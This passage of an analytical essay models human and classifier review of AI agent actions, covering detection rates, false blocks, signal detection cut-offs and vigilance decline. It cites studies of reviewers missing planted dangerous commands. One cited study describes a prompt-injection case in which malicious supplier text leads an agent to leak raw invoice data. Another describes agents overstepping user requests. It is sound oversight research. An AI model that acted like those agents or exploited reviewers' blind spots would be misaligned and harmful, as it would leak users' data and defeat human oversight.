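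Still, for some assets, volatility ranks risk in nearly the same way as specialized measures of downside risk. Estrada ranked 47 national stock markets and 65 industries by volatility and by seven measures of downside risk, and found an average correlation of 0.86 between the rankings. But each market or industry was a portfolio of many companies, so this is weak evidence about a stream of small gains with an occasional disaster. In the running example, volatility and downside risk also agree closely, but only because the rare large losses dominate both. They disagree when harms are small and false blocks are common.

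Acerbi and Tasche's *Expected Shortfall* (2001) defines expected shortfall as the average loss in the worst A% of cases, for a chosen percentage A. With a large sample, one sorts the outcomes from worst to best and averages the worst A%. For the running example, the table uses the worst 1% of proposals.

| Policy | Standard deviation | Semideviation | Expected shortfall (worst 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
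| No review | 10.05 | 10.00 | 100 |
| Weak reviewer | 9.27 | 9.22 | 85 |
| Strong reviewer | 3.19 | 3.16 | 10 |
| Perfect reviewer | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

With the strong reviewer, 0.1% of proposals lose 100 each. The other 0.9% in the worst 1% are blocked actions, which are worth 0, so the average loss across the worst 1% is 10. In this example the expected shortfall falls in proportion to the miss rate, which makes it easier to interpret than the standard deviation.

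Acerbi and Tasche proposed expected shortfall as a replacement for value-at-risk, which is the smallest loss in the worst A% of cases. Value-at-risk doesn't measure how much worse losses get beyond that point. For the worst 1% of proposals, it is 0 under both the weak reviewer and the strong one, because that 1% includes some harmless blocked actions. It would still be 0 if L were a million. The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international banking standards, later announced a shift from value-at-risk to expected shortfall to capture "tail risk". Its *Internal models approach* now requires banks that use their own risk models to calculate expected shortfall every day for the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

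Expected shortfall depends heavily on the percentage chosen. Over the worst 0.1% of proposals, it is 100 whether there is no reviewer, the weak one or the strong one. A veto makes large losses rarer but does not shrink the ones that get through.

### A thousand actions

An agent on a long task may propose hundreds or thousands of actions. Suppose it proposes 1,000, and missing one harmful action doesn't make the reviewer any more or less likely to miss another. The means and variances of the individual outcomes then add up, so the total has a mean of 1,000M and a standard deviation √1,000 (about 32) times that of a single action. The chance that at least one harmful action runs is 1 − (1 − b)^1,000.

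| Policy | Mean total | Standard deviation | Chance that any harmful action runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | −10 | 318 | over 99.9% |
| Weak reviewer | 110 | 293 | over 99.9% |
| Strong reviewer | 885 | 101 | 63% |
| Perfect reviewer | 990 | 3 | 0% |

The total becomes more predictable relative to its size as the number of actions grows, because its mean grows in proportion to that number and its standard deviation only with the square root. The mean exceeds the standard deviation after about 13 actions with the strong reviewer and about 7,000 with the weak one. After 1,000 actions with the weak reviewer, the average total is positive, but roughly a third of deployments still end with a loss.

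The risk of harm in the last column grows with the number of proposals. The strong reviewer lets through one harmful proposal in every 1,000 it reviews, so a deployment with 1,000 proposals has one harmful action on average. About 37% of such deployments have none, another 37% have exactly one, and the rest have two or more.

Figures for single steps can badly understate how often people would have to get involved in whole tasks. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchases, which averaged a little over six recorded events each, to test a rule for which steps an AI agent could take alone. The rule would send a step to a person if the log held too few precedents, if what came next varied too much among those precedents, or if too much money was involved. At one setting, 72.2% of steps needed no person, but only 49.6% of purchases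 could go from start to finish without one. At a stricter setting, those figures fell to 53.3% of steps and 7.1% of purchases.

### When the first harm is fatal

Adding up gains and losses makes sense only if the work can continue after a loss, and some losses end it. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a company's records may end the project, which would also lose the gains the project would have made later.

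If every harmful action that is carried out is fatal in this sense, the chance of surviving n actions is (1 − b)^n. The average length of a run, counting the fatal action, is 1 + (1 − b) + (1 − b)² + … = 1/b. That is 100 actions with no reviewer, 118 with the weak reviewer and 1,000 with the strong one. The weak reviewer clearly improved the average outcome but lengthens the average run by only 18 actions.

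These averages are higher than a typical project would see, because a few very long runs pull them up. With the strong reviewer, half of all runs end by the 693rd action. A project planned for 1,000 actions would gain about 623 on average, compared with 985 if it always ran to the end.

False blocks reduce what the project earns before the run ends, but they don't affect how long the run lasts. Those earnings average ag/b, which is 99 with no reviewer, 113 with the weak one and 985 with the strong one.

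With a harm rate of 1%, a project would need a reviewer who catches about 99.9% of harmful actions to have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a harmful one being missed. With the strong reviewer, it would instead need an AI with a harm rate of about 0.01%. The two changes have the same effect because b is the harm rate multiplied by the miss rate.

### When misses come together

All of these figures for long runs assume that misses are independent, but a reviewer may miss several harmful actions for the same reason. For example, a programmer who doesn't know that a folder belongs to another team will probably approve every deletion in it. Reviewers can also share blind spots, so a second reviewer may miss some of the same harmful actions as the first.

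Pal and Bhattacharya built a simple simulated agent from the earlier 80% of purchases in their data and tested it on the rest, counting a step as correct if it matched what had really happened next. A formula that treated the steps as independent predicted that 40.4% of purchases would finish without a wrong step by the agent. The actual figure was 49.6%, even though the agent was slightly less accurate on individual steps than the formula assumed, because its mistakes were concentrated in fewer purchases. Multiplying the rates for single steps can therefore give the wrong answer for a whole task. The test does not show how strongly a reviewer's misses cluster, since it assumed that people always handled their own steps correctly.

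As an extreme case, suppose the strong reviewer misses every harmful action in 10% of deployments and catches every one in the other 90%. The detection rate across all deployments is still 90%. The false-block rate stays at 0.5%, and each deployment again has 1,000 proposals.

| | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 885 | 885 |
| Standard deviation | 101 | 316 |
| Average total in the worst tenth of deployments | about 680 | −15 |
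| Chance that any harmful action runs | 63% | 10% |

The mean doesn't change, because an average of one harmful action runs per deployment in both cases, but the spread is three times as large. A deployment averages 985 if the reviewer can see the harm and −15 if they can't, a difference of 1,000. Uncertainty about which kind of deployment it will be adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000², or 90,000, to the variance. Variation within each kind adds about 10,100, which brings the standard deviation to 316.

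Longer runs don't help either. Over 10,000 actions, the mean is 8,850 whether misses are independent or shared, but the standard deviation is 319 with independent misses and about 3,000 with shared ones. Independent misses partly average out, while a shared blind spot affects every action in the deployment. Acerbi and Tasche make the same point about investments, where a portfolio's risk equals the sum of its parts' risks only if the same events can trigger all of them, and is otherwise smaller.

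The chance of any harm falls from 63% when misses are independent to 10% when they are shared. With independent misses, most deployments have one or two harmful actions. With shared misses, one deployment in ten has about ten harmful actions and the rest have none. If losses add up, ten harmful actions in one deployment do ten times as much damage as one, so anybody who fears a very bad result should prefer independent misses. If the first harmful action is fatal, the other nine do no further damage, and 90% of deployments survive 1,000 actions with shared misses, compared with 37% with independent ones.

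This advantage can disappear for an organization with many projects. A company might run 100 of them with the same automated classifier as the reviewer, where the first harmful action ends a project. If misses are independent, the company loses about 63 projects on average. If the classifier has a 10% chance of being blind in each project separately, the average falls to ten. If it instead has a 10% chance of being blind in all the projects and is otherwise blind in none, the average is still ten, but the company has a 10% chance of losing every project at once, compared with practically zero when misses are independent.

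An ordinary test of the reviewer, using one harmful action from each of many deployments, wouldn't show whether the misses are independent or shared, because the reviewer catches about 90% of the actions in both cases. To find out, the tester would have to present several harmful actions within the same deployment and see whether the reviewer tends to miss them together.

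## How readily a reviewer should block

So far, each reviewer has had a fixed detection rate, d, and false-block rate, f. But a reviewer can change both by being more or less suspicious. A programmer who refuses every command that looks slightly odd will stop more harmful actions and hold up more good ones than a programmer who refuses only blatant deletions. Skill limits which combinations of d and f are possible, and the reviewer picks one by setting a cut-off for how strong the evidence of harm must be before they block.

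### Skill and suspicion

Signal detection theory measures a reviewer's skill separately from how readily the reviewer suspects a problem. It was first used in the 1950s to measure how well electronic receivers picked out noisy radio signals, as Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) recount in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*. Psychologists soon extended it to people. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check an AI's outputs.

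The theory reduces everything the reviewer notices about an action to one number, which is higher the more harmful the action looks. Harmful actions tend to score higher than good ones, but the scores overlap. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) illustrate this overlap with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 30 could come from either.

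In the simplest version, the scores of good actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful actions follow an identical curve with mean d′. The distance d′ (pronounced "d-prime", and not to be confused with the detection rate d) measures skill. A reviewer who blocks every action that scores above a cut-off t has the rates

f = 1 − Φ(t)

d = 1 − Φ(t − d′),

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. The table shows some of the choices open to a reviewer with d′ = 2. The likelihood ratio is the height of the harmful curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the good one. The last two columns use the running example's g = 1 and L = 100, with review free.

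| Cut-off t | Good actions blocked (f) | Harmful actions blocked (d) | Likelihood ratio at t | Expected value, p = 1% | Expected value, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 55 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 7.4 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The plot of d against f for every possible cut-off is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the cut-off moves the reviewer along the curve, while more skill raises the whole curve.

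Anyone who has measured both rates can calculate the reviewer's skill from them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when language models choose to act, gives the standard estimate, d′ = z(d) − z(f), where z is the inverse of Φ. The weak reviewer in the running example has a d′ of 0.84 and the strong one 3.86. Swets and colleagues describe two ways of reading mammograms. One catches 80% of cancers and flags 20% of healthy women, which gives a d′ of 1.68. The other catches 95% and flags 50%, which gives 1.64. Readers using them are therefore almost equally skilled and differ mainly in how readily they flag cancer.

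Skill also depends on what the reviewer can see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) covers both whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely and whether the overseer can detect them. A programmer who sees only a deletion command, and not who owns the folder, will have a low d′ however carefully they read the command.

A reviewer's cut-off can move even when the actions under review stay the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The models could always see the evidence that exposed the error, and on average they caught at least 99% of errors. The study varied an account of how carefully another AI had supposedly checked the recommendation. As the account became more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to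 rejecting 96%, while the two Anthropic models in the test barely changed. A test that measured only detection would have missed this shift. If a reviewer in the running example caught every harmful action, the same shift would cut the expected value from 0.42 to 0.04.

### The best cut-off

Suppose a reviewer lowers the cut-off slightly, so that f and d both rise by small amounts. The extra false blocks cost (1 − p)g times the rise in f, and the extra detections save pL times the rise in d. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile as long as

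(rise in d)/(rise in f) > (1 − p)g / (pL).

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which equals the likelihood ratio at the cut-off. The reviewer should block an action when the evidence is more than (1 − p)g/(pL) times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a good one. Swets and colleagues credit the general rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who published it in 1954. The earlier break-even condition compared (1 − p)g/(pL) with d/f, which is an average over everything the reviewer blocks. The best cut-off depends instead on the next action they might block.

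With two equal bell curves, the best cut-off is

t = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)g/(pL)]/d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the running example, (1 − p)g/(pL) is 0.99. A reviewer with d′ = 2 should set t at 0.995, which catches 84% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 16% of good ones. The expected value is 0.674 per action.

By this standard, both reviewers in the running example block too seldom. If the bell curves describe them correctly, the weak reviewer would do best to block 34% of good actions to catch 67% of harmful ones, raising the expected value from 0.11 to 0.32. The strong reviewer would do best to block 2.7% of good actions to catch 97% of harmful ones, raising it from 0.885 to 0.936. The weak reviewer is behaving as if a harmful action caused a loss of 29, and the strong one as if it caused a loss of 8, when the true loss is 100. They might equally have the right L in mind but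 believe that harm is rarer than it is, which would lead to the same cut-off.

Losses also differ from action to action, so a reviewer who can see what is at stake should use a separate cut-off for each kind of action. At a harm rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio needed to justify blocking is 9.9 if a harmful action would lose 10, but only 0.099 if it would lose 1,000. In the second case, the reviewer should block even when the evidence somewhat favours the action being good.

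A reviewer who can't see the stakes should use the best cut-off for the average loss, which is different from the average of the best cut-offs for each possible loss. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a commuter who looks at the sky and decides whether to cycle or drive, without knowing whether any rain would be light or heavy. In the running example, suppose harmful actions are equally likely to lose 10 or 190. With d′ = 2, the best cut-offs for the two losses average 1.41, but the best single cut-off is still 0.995, the one for the average loss of 100.

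### Why a good reviewer misses more as the AI improves

As harm gets rarer, the right side of the rule grows, so the reviewer needs stronger evidence to justify a block. The next table shows the results of using the best cut-off at different harm rates, for a reviewer with d′ = 2.

| Harm rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Harmful actions caught | Good actions blocked | Harmful actions that run, per 10,000 proposals | Share of blocks that are right |
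|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 99% | 58% | 14 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 44% | 1.6% | 6 | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10% | 0.05% | 1 | 2.0% |

When the harm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the reviewer catches 44% of harmful actions instead of 84%, even though their skill and attention haven't changed. An action is still worth blocking only if its chance of being harmful is above 1 in 101, and when harmful actions are rarer, it takes much stronger evidence of harm to raise the chance to that level.

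Accidents therefore fall proportionally less than the AI's harm rate does. When the harm rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the number of harmful actions that run falls by a factor of less than three. When the harm rate falls from 10% to 1%, that number rises slightly, from 14 to 16 per 10,000. The AI with the 1% harm rate is still much better than the one with 10%, though accident counts alone would not show it. Its expected value is 0.67 instead of 0.24, because the reviewer no longer has to block more than half of the good work.

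At a harm rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who keeps the old cut-off still blocks 16% of good actions and achieves 0.82 per action, worse than the 0.90 from having no reviewer. De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026) warn of the same problem in medical screening in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*. A common way to choose a cut-off is to maximize d − f, without accounting for how common the disease is. When few people are infected, they note, this can produce enough false positives to overwhelm the laboratories that do confirmatory tests.

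The opposite mistake lowers the expected value more here. If the reviewer has adjusted to a harm rate of 0.1% and it rises to 1%, perhaps because the AI has started on an unfamiliar kind of task, the expected value is 0.41 instead of the 0.67 they could have had by adjusting to the new rate. The reviewer can't respond until they notice the change, and because they require stronger evidence before blocking, they stop fewer of the actions that would reveal it.

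A low detection rate alone is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. People do tend to adjust their cut-off in this direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found fewer misses and more false alarms when targets were more common. But fatigue and habit can also cause misses, so a tester has to measure the false-alarm rate f as well as the detection rate d, and check whether d′ has fallen, to tell a change in skill from a change in cut-off.

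### How often a block is right

The share of blocked actions that really were harmful is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

For every 1,000 proposals in the running example, the strong reviewer blocks about 14, of which 9 are harmful, so about 65% of its blocks are right. The weak reviewer blocks about 31, of which 1.5 are harmful, so only about 5% of its blocks are right.

With d′ = 2 and a harm rate of 1%, a reviewer using the best possible cut-off is wrong in 19 blocks out of 20. The 19 wrong blocks lose a total value of 19, while the one correct block prevents a loss of 100. Trying to increase the share of correct blocks can make a reviewer worse. The strong reviewer's best cut-off would raise the expected value but lower that share from 65% to 27%.

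A programmer has to deal with every harmless command the reviewer blocks, but never sees the disasters that correct blocks prevent. If the programmer can override refusals and does so half the time without investigating, d and f both halve, and so does the reviewer's improvement over no review.

Designers of cockpit and control-room alarms call this the cry-wolf effect. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm when it sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). False alarms weaken compliance, and misses weaken reliance. For a veto, compliance means respecting a refusal, and reliance means trusting an approval. Lowering the cut-off for blocking gives people less reason to respect each refusal and more reason to trust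 each approval.

Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots steer a cursor while an imperfect alarm helped them watch for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment the alarm made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and in the other it made four false alarms for every miss. Pilots complied less with the second alarm, yet they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. This supports accepting some extra false alarms when misses are harmful. But more than half of the aircraft in the experiments were on a collision course, so even the second alarm was right 72% of the time. Pilots might have treated an alarm that was right 5% of the time very differently.

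One response is to send blocked actions for a second look instead of refusing them outright. A false block then does less harm, which justifies a lower cut-off for blocking.

### Reviewers who dislike variance

The best cut-off so far maximizes the average outcome. Someone who also dislikes uncertainty might instead maximize

M − kV,

where M is the mean outcome, V is the variance, and k is the penalty for each unit of variance. As before, a is the share of proposals that are good and run, b is the share that are harmful and run, M = ag − bL, and V = ag² + bL² − M².

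Blocking a small extra share of good actions lowers a. Per unit of a, the mean falls by g and the variance by g² − 2Mg, so the reviewer loses

g[1 − k(g − 2M)].

Blocking a small extra share of harmful actions lowers b. Per unit of b, the mean rises by L and the variance falls by L² + 2ML, so the reviewer gains

L[1 + k(L + 2M)].

These replace g and L in the earlier rule. The reviewer should now block when the likelihood ratio exceeds

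(1 − p)g[1 − k(g − 2M)] / (pL[1 + k(L + 2M)]).

M depends on the cut-off, so the two must be solved together. With p = 1%, d′ = 2 and k = 0.01, M is 0.646. The first bracket is almost 1 and the second is about 2, so the penalty makes a harmful action count about twice as much. The likelihood ratio needed to block falls from 0.99 to 0.49. The reviewer catches 91% of harmful actions instead of 84%, and blocks 26% of good ones instead of 16%. The mean falls only from 0.674 to 0.646, while the standard deviation falls from 4.0 to 3.0.

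A reviewer who dislikes variance should block more than one who cares only about the mean, even though extra false blocks can raise the variance. At the cut-off that maximizes the mean, blocking slightly more loses as much value in good work as it prevents in damage. The mean therefore stays the same while some outcomes move to 0, so the average squared outcome and the variance both fall. This holds for small and large harms, but the size of the effect depends heavily on L. With the same k, a reviewer who dislikes variance would give a harm of 1,000 about eleven times as much weight as one who cares only about the mean.

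Similarly, Felder and Mayrhofer (2014) show in *Risk Preferences* that a risk-averse decision maker should treat patients on weaker evidence, because effective treatment prevents the worst outcome, an untreated illness. Lynn and colleagues likewise expect a risk-averse commuter to drive more often, because a cyclist could get caught in heavy rain.

For a given k, the best cut-off is the same for a long run of independent actions as for a single action, because the total mean and variance both grow in proportion to the number of actions. If misses tend to occur together, the extra variance is a further reason to set a low cut-off. However, lowering the cut-off helps little if the reviewer has a blind spot that makes harmful actions look completely ordinary.

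### Reviewers with their own stakes

A reviewer may care about g and L only as far as they affect them personally. If so, the reviewer's own losses from a false block and from a miss replace g and L in the rule for the cut-off. Someone who would lose their job over an accident but hears nothing about delayed work has a strong reason to block. A reviewer whose manager counts how many actions they clear per hour has a reason to approve.

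The table compares four reviewers with equal skill (d′ = 2) at a harm rate of 1%. The third gives misses ten times the correct weight relative to false blocks, and the fourth gives them a tenth of the correct weight.

| Reviewer's aim | Harmful actions caught | Good actions blocked | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average outcome | 84% | 16% | 0.67 | 4.0 |
| Less variance (k = 0.01) | 91% | 26% | 0.65 | 3.0 |
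| Avoiding blame for accidents | 98% | 56% | 0.42 | 1.3 |
| Keeping work moving | 44% | 1.6% | 0.42 | 7.5 |

The last two reviewers do equally badly on average, but the spread of outcomes is more than five times as large for the one who wants to keep work moving. An organization that fears disasters might reasonably prefer the one who worries about blame, even though that reviewer stops more than half of the good work.

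Drug regulators hold a similar veto, since they can refuse a drug but can't replace it with a better one. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) compared the usual standard for clinical trials with the one that would minimize the expected harm to patients. The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing and an effective one about an 80% chance, so d is 97.5% and f is about 20%. Trial designers can also increase d′ by enrolling more patients, so Montazerhodjat and Lo chose the trial size and the cut-off together.

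The estimates of harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one came from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly all patients with advanced disease within five years, the best standard would give an ineffective drug a 27.9% chance of passing. That chance was 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure, and 1.2% for prostate cancer. The usual standard is therefore too lenient for prostate cancer drugs.

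Fear of being blamed more for approving a bad drug than for refusing a good one could explain the result for the deadliest diseases, but not the one for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo did not measure officials' motives, though they call regulators' caution understandable because harmful drugs have reached the market even under current standards. A simpler explanation is that regulators apply much the same cut-off to diseases with very different stakes, which would explain both results. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the conventional cut-offs to other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product matters far less than denying a dying patient an effective drug.

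An employer could try to correct a reviewer's incentives by penalizing misses and false blocks in the ratio of L to g. That requires finding both kinds of mistake. People often notice when a harmful action runs, but a blocked good action looks the same afterwards as a blocked harmful one. Unless someone examines a sample of the blocked actions, the reviewer will mostly hear about the misses.

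## How reliable human reviewers have proved

Measuring a reviewer's detection rate requires planting harmful actions and counting how many the reviewer stops. Anthropic published a test of this kind in August 2026, when it announced that its classifier would become the default reviewer for many Claude Code users. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt could not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

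The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the classifier's rate stayed the same throughout.

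With more than a thousand testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two points. The artificial setting is a more serious limitation. The testers had no files or customers of their own at stake, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. Someone guarding a company's live database would probably read more carefully, though the study does not show how much more.

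Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt, or that every tester reads about one prompt in seven. Recruiting careful readers could solve the problem only in the first case. For the same reason, the decline from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people at different points in a session rather than following the same people throughout.

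Anthropic also sells the product that contains the classifier, and the result supported a decision it announced in the same article. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic did not report how often the testers blocked harmless commands.

### The result in the running example

Without that false-block rate, nobody can calculate what the testers' veto would be worth. In the running example, if review is free, a reviewer with d = 13.6% has an expected value of 0.126 − 0.99f. This is better than allowing everything if f is below 13.7%, and better than blocking everything if f is below 12.7%.

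Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts in ordinary work, which offers one way to estimate the missing figure. If harm is rare, nearly all of those refusals block harmless commands, so f is about 3%. For the classifier, the table uses the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on ordinary actions in a different test.

| Reviewer | d | f (assumed) | Expected value per action |
|---|---|---|---|
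| Testers early in a session | 17% | 3% | 0.130 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 3% | 0.096 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.010 |
| Classifier | 89% | 0.4% | 0.876 |

After 50 prompts, the testers' veto is worth barely more than blocking everything.

The classifier's lead hardly depends on these assumptions. Even if the testers never refused a harmless command, the classifier would do better unless it blocked more than 76% of good actions. The assumptions matter more at a harm rate of 0.1%, where the classifier would beat such testers only if it blocked less than about 7.5% of good actions.

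Knowing the false-block rate would also help explain why testers did worse later in a session. If f stayed at 3% while d fell from 17% to 5%, their skill (d′) fell from 0.93 to 0.24. But if f also fell, from 3% to 0.5%, their skill didn't change and they only became more willing to approve.

### Long watches and rare signals

Research on this decline began in the Second World War, when British radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more German submarines as their watch went on. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Mackworth reproduced the problem with a simulated radar display. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks showed the same pattern, with at least half of the loss occurring in the first 15 minutes, according to *Vigilance and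 Target Detection*, a review for the US National Research Council.

People also detect a smaller share of signals, and respond more slowly, when signals are rare. People who first practise with frequent signals do better in later tests than people who practise with rare ones, whether signals in the test are frequent or rare. An organization may therefore have reason to train its reviewers on many planted harmful actions, even if real ones almost never occur.

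Observers miss more signals when harmless events arrive faster, even if signals make up the same proportion of events. If this carries over to approval prompts, people would review an agent's requests less reliably if it asked twice as often, even if the same proportion of its requests were harmful.

In many of these experiments, false alarms fell along with detections. The observers' d′ held steady while their cut-off rose, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. A rational reviewer would make the same adjustment. Skill declined mainly in demanding tasks, where signals were hard to distinguish, events came quickly or observers had to remember information. Reviewing an agent can involve all three difficulties. A harmful command may look like a routine one, prompts can arrive every few seconds, and the reviewer may need to remember what the agent did ten steps ago.

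Practice can help. In one experiment the review describes, people who had practised a task over several hundred trials until it became automatic showed no decline during a watch. But that kind of practice works only if the signals always look alike, and harmful commands vary far more than blips on a screen.

### Pilots who consented to mistakes

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action without understanding what it will do. Olson and Sarter (2001) studied this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to air traffic controllers' instructions about route, altitude and speed. The aircraft's automated systems proposed how to carry out the instructions, and the pilot could reject their proposals. Every descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to object.

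The conflicts were of two kinds, defined earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, as when a pilot is instructed to descend to an altitude higher than the aircraft's. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is acceptable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect.

Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example from the 757. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits set for the descent. Pilots tend to check that the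 computer has done what they asked, so they often don't look for a deletion they didn't request. A programmer who approves a command to install a package could similarly overlook a script that runs during the installation.

In a simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers. Detection didn't improve steadily with experience. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation did something inappropriate. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it.

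A smaller experiment shows how much detection can depend on the type of error. *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness* (Hahn and Hansman, 1992) tested nine airline pilots in a simulator, mixing unacceptable clearances with ordinary ones. The pilots caught 96% of the 83 clearances that would have taken them into a thunderstorm, but only 55% of the 52 routing errors, such as a route towards the wrong destination. They treated avoiding storms as their own responsibility, and flying into one is never acceptable. But an odd route might have had a good reason they couldn't see from the cockpit.

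The display affected how soon pilots noticed that a clearance led into a storm. When the new route appeared on the same map as the weather radar, they rejected every such clearance immediately. When clearances came as text or by voice, they rejected only about half immediately and caught nearly all the rest later, sometimes after accepting them. They could catch these late because an aircraft takes time to reach a storm. A shell command usually runs as soon as the programmer approves it, so only an immediate rejection would stop it.

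### Automation bias and trust

Automation bias, or trusting a computer's suggestion too readily, is a common explanation for misses like these. Olson cites a study of a flight-planning aid that sometimes failed to account for a storm's path. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions.

However, trust in machines doesn't explain all of the misses. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation on the same kinds of conflict, found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automated systems both contributed to poor detection. If trusting the automation were the main problem, the pilots who distrusted it should have caught more errors. Olson attributes the misses to pilots being unable to predict what the system would do and getting too little feedback from it. Showing reviewers the consequences of an action might therefore help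 more than warning them to be more sceptical.

The evidence on whether automation itself makes reviewers less aware is mixed. In Olson's simulator study, pilots whose clearances loaded into the flight computer automatically knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an impossible descent. But in Hahn and Hansman's study, pilots caught 64% of routing errors when the computer loaded the clearance and 42% when they typed it in themselves. The sample was too small to confirm the difference, but Hahn and Hansman thought typing might have distracted the pilots from judging the route.

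### Reviewers who see more, and do better

Recent experiments with AI agents have produced much higher detection rates than Anthropic's. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the filename looks ordinary, so a reviewer can recognize the harm only by connecting the request with an earlier step.

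Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four interfaces. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant ones and stated their combined effect in one place. The last two columns apply the measured rates to the running example at two harm rates, assuming review is free.

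| Interface | d | f | Median time | Expected value, p = 1% | Expected value, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 s | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Exact details added | 57% | 10% | 23 s | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Instructions and log added | 68% | 13% | 39 s | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Same facts, linked | 76% | 14% | 33 s | 0.61 | 0.83 |

The volunteers' d′ rose from 1.26 with the first interface to 1.77 with the last, so the extra information made them better at telling harmful requests from good ones, as well as more suspicious. At a harm rate of 1%, the information is clearly worth having. If a good action saves ten minutes, the extra 17 seconds of review subtracts about 0.03 per action, while the better decisions add 0.25. At 0.1%, however, having no reviewer yields 0.90, and all four groups do worse than that. The best-informed group does worst because it blocks the most good work.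 Real reviewers would probably block less often if harm were that rare, whereas the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious because half of the requests they saw were harmful.

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the further benefit of linking it is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that linking reduced approvals of harmful requests by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each interface.

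In another experiment, people reviewing each action did at least as well as an automated reviewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second left this to a language model. A third group set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

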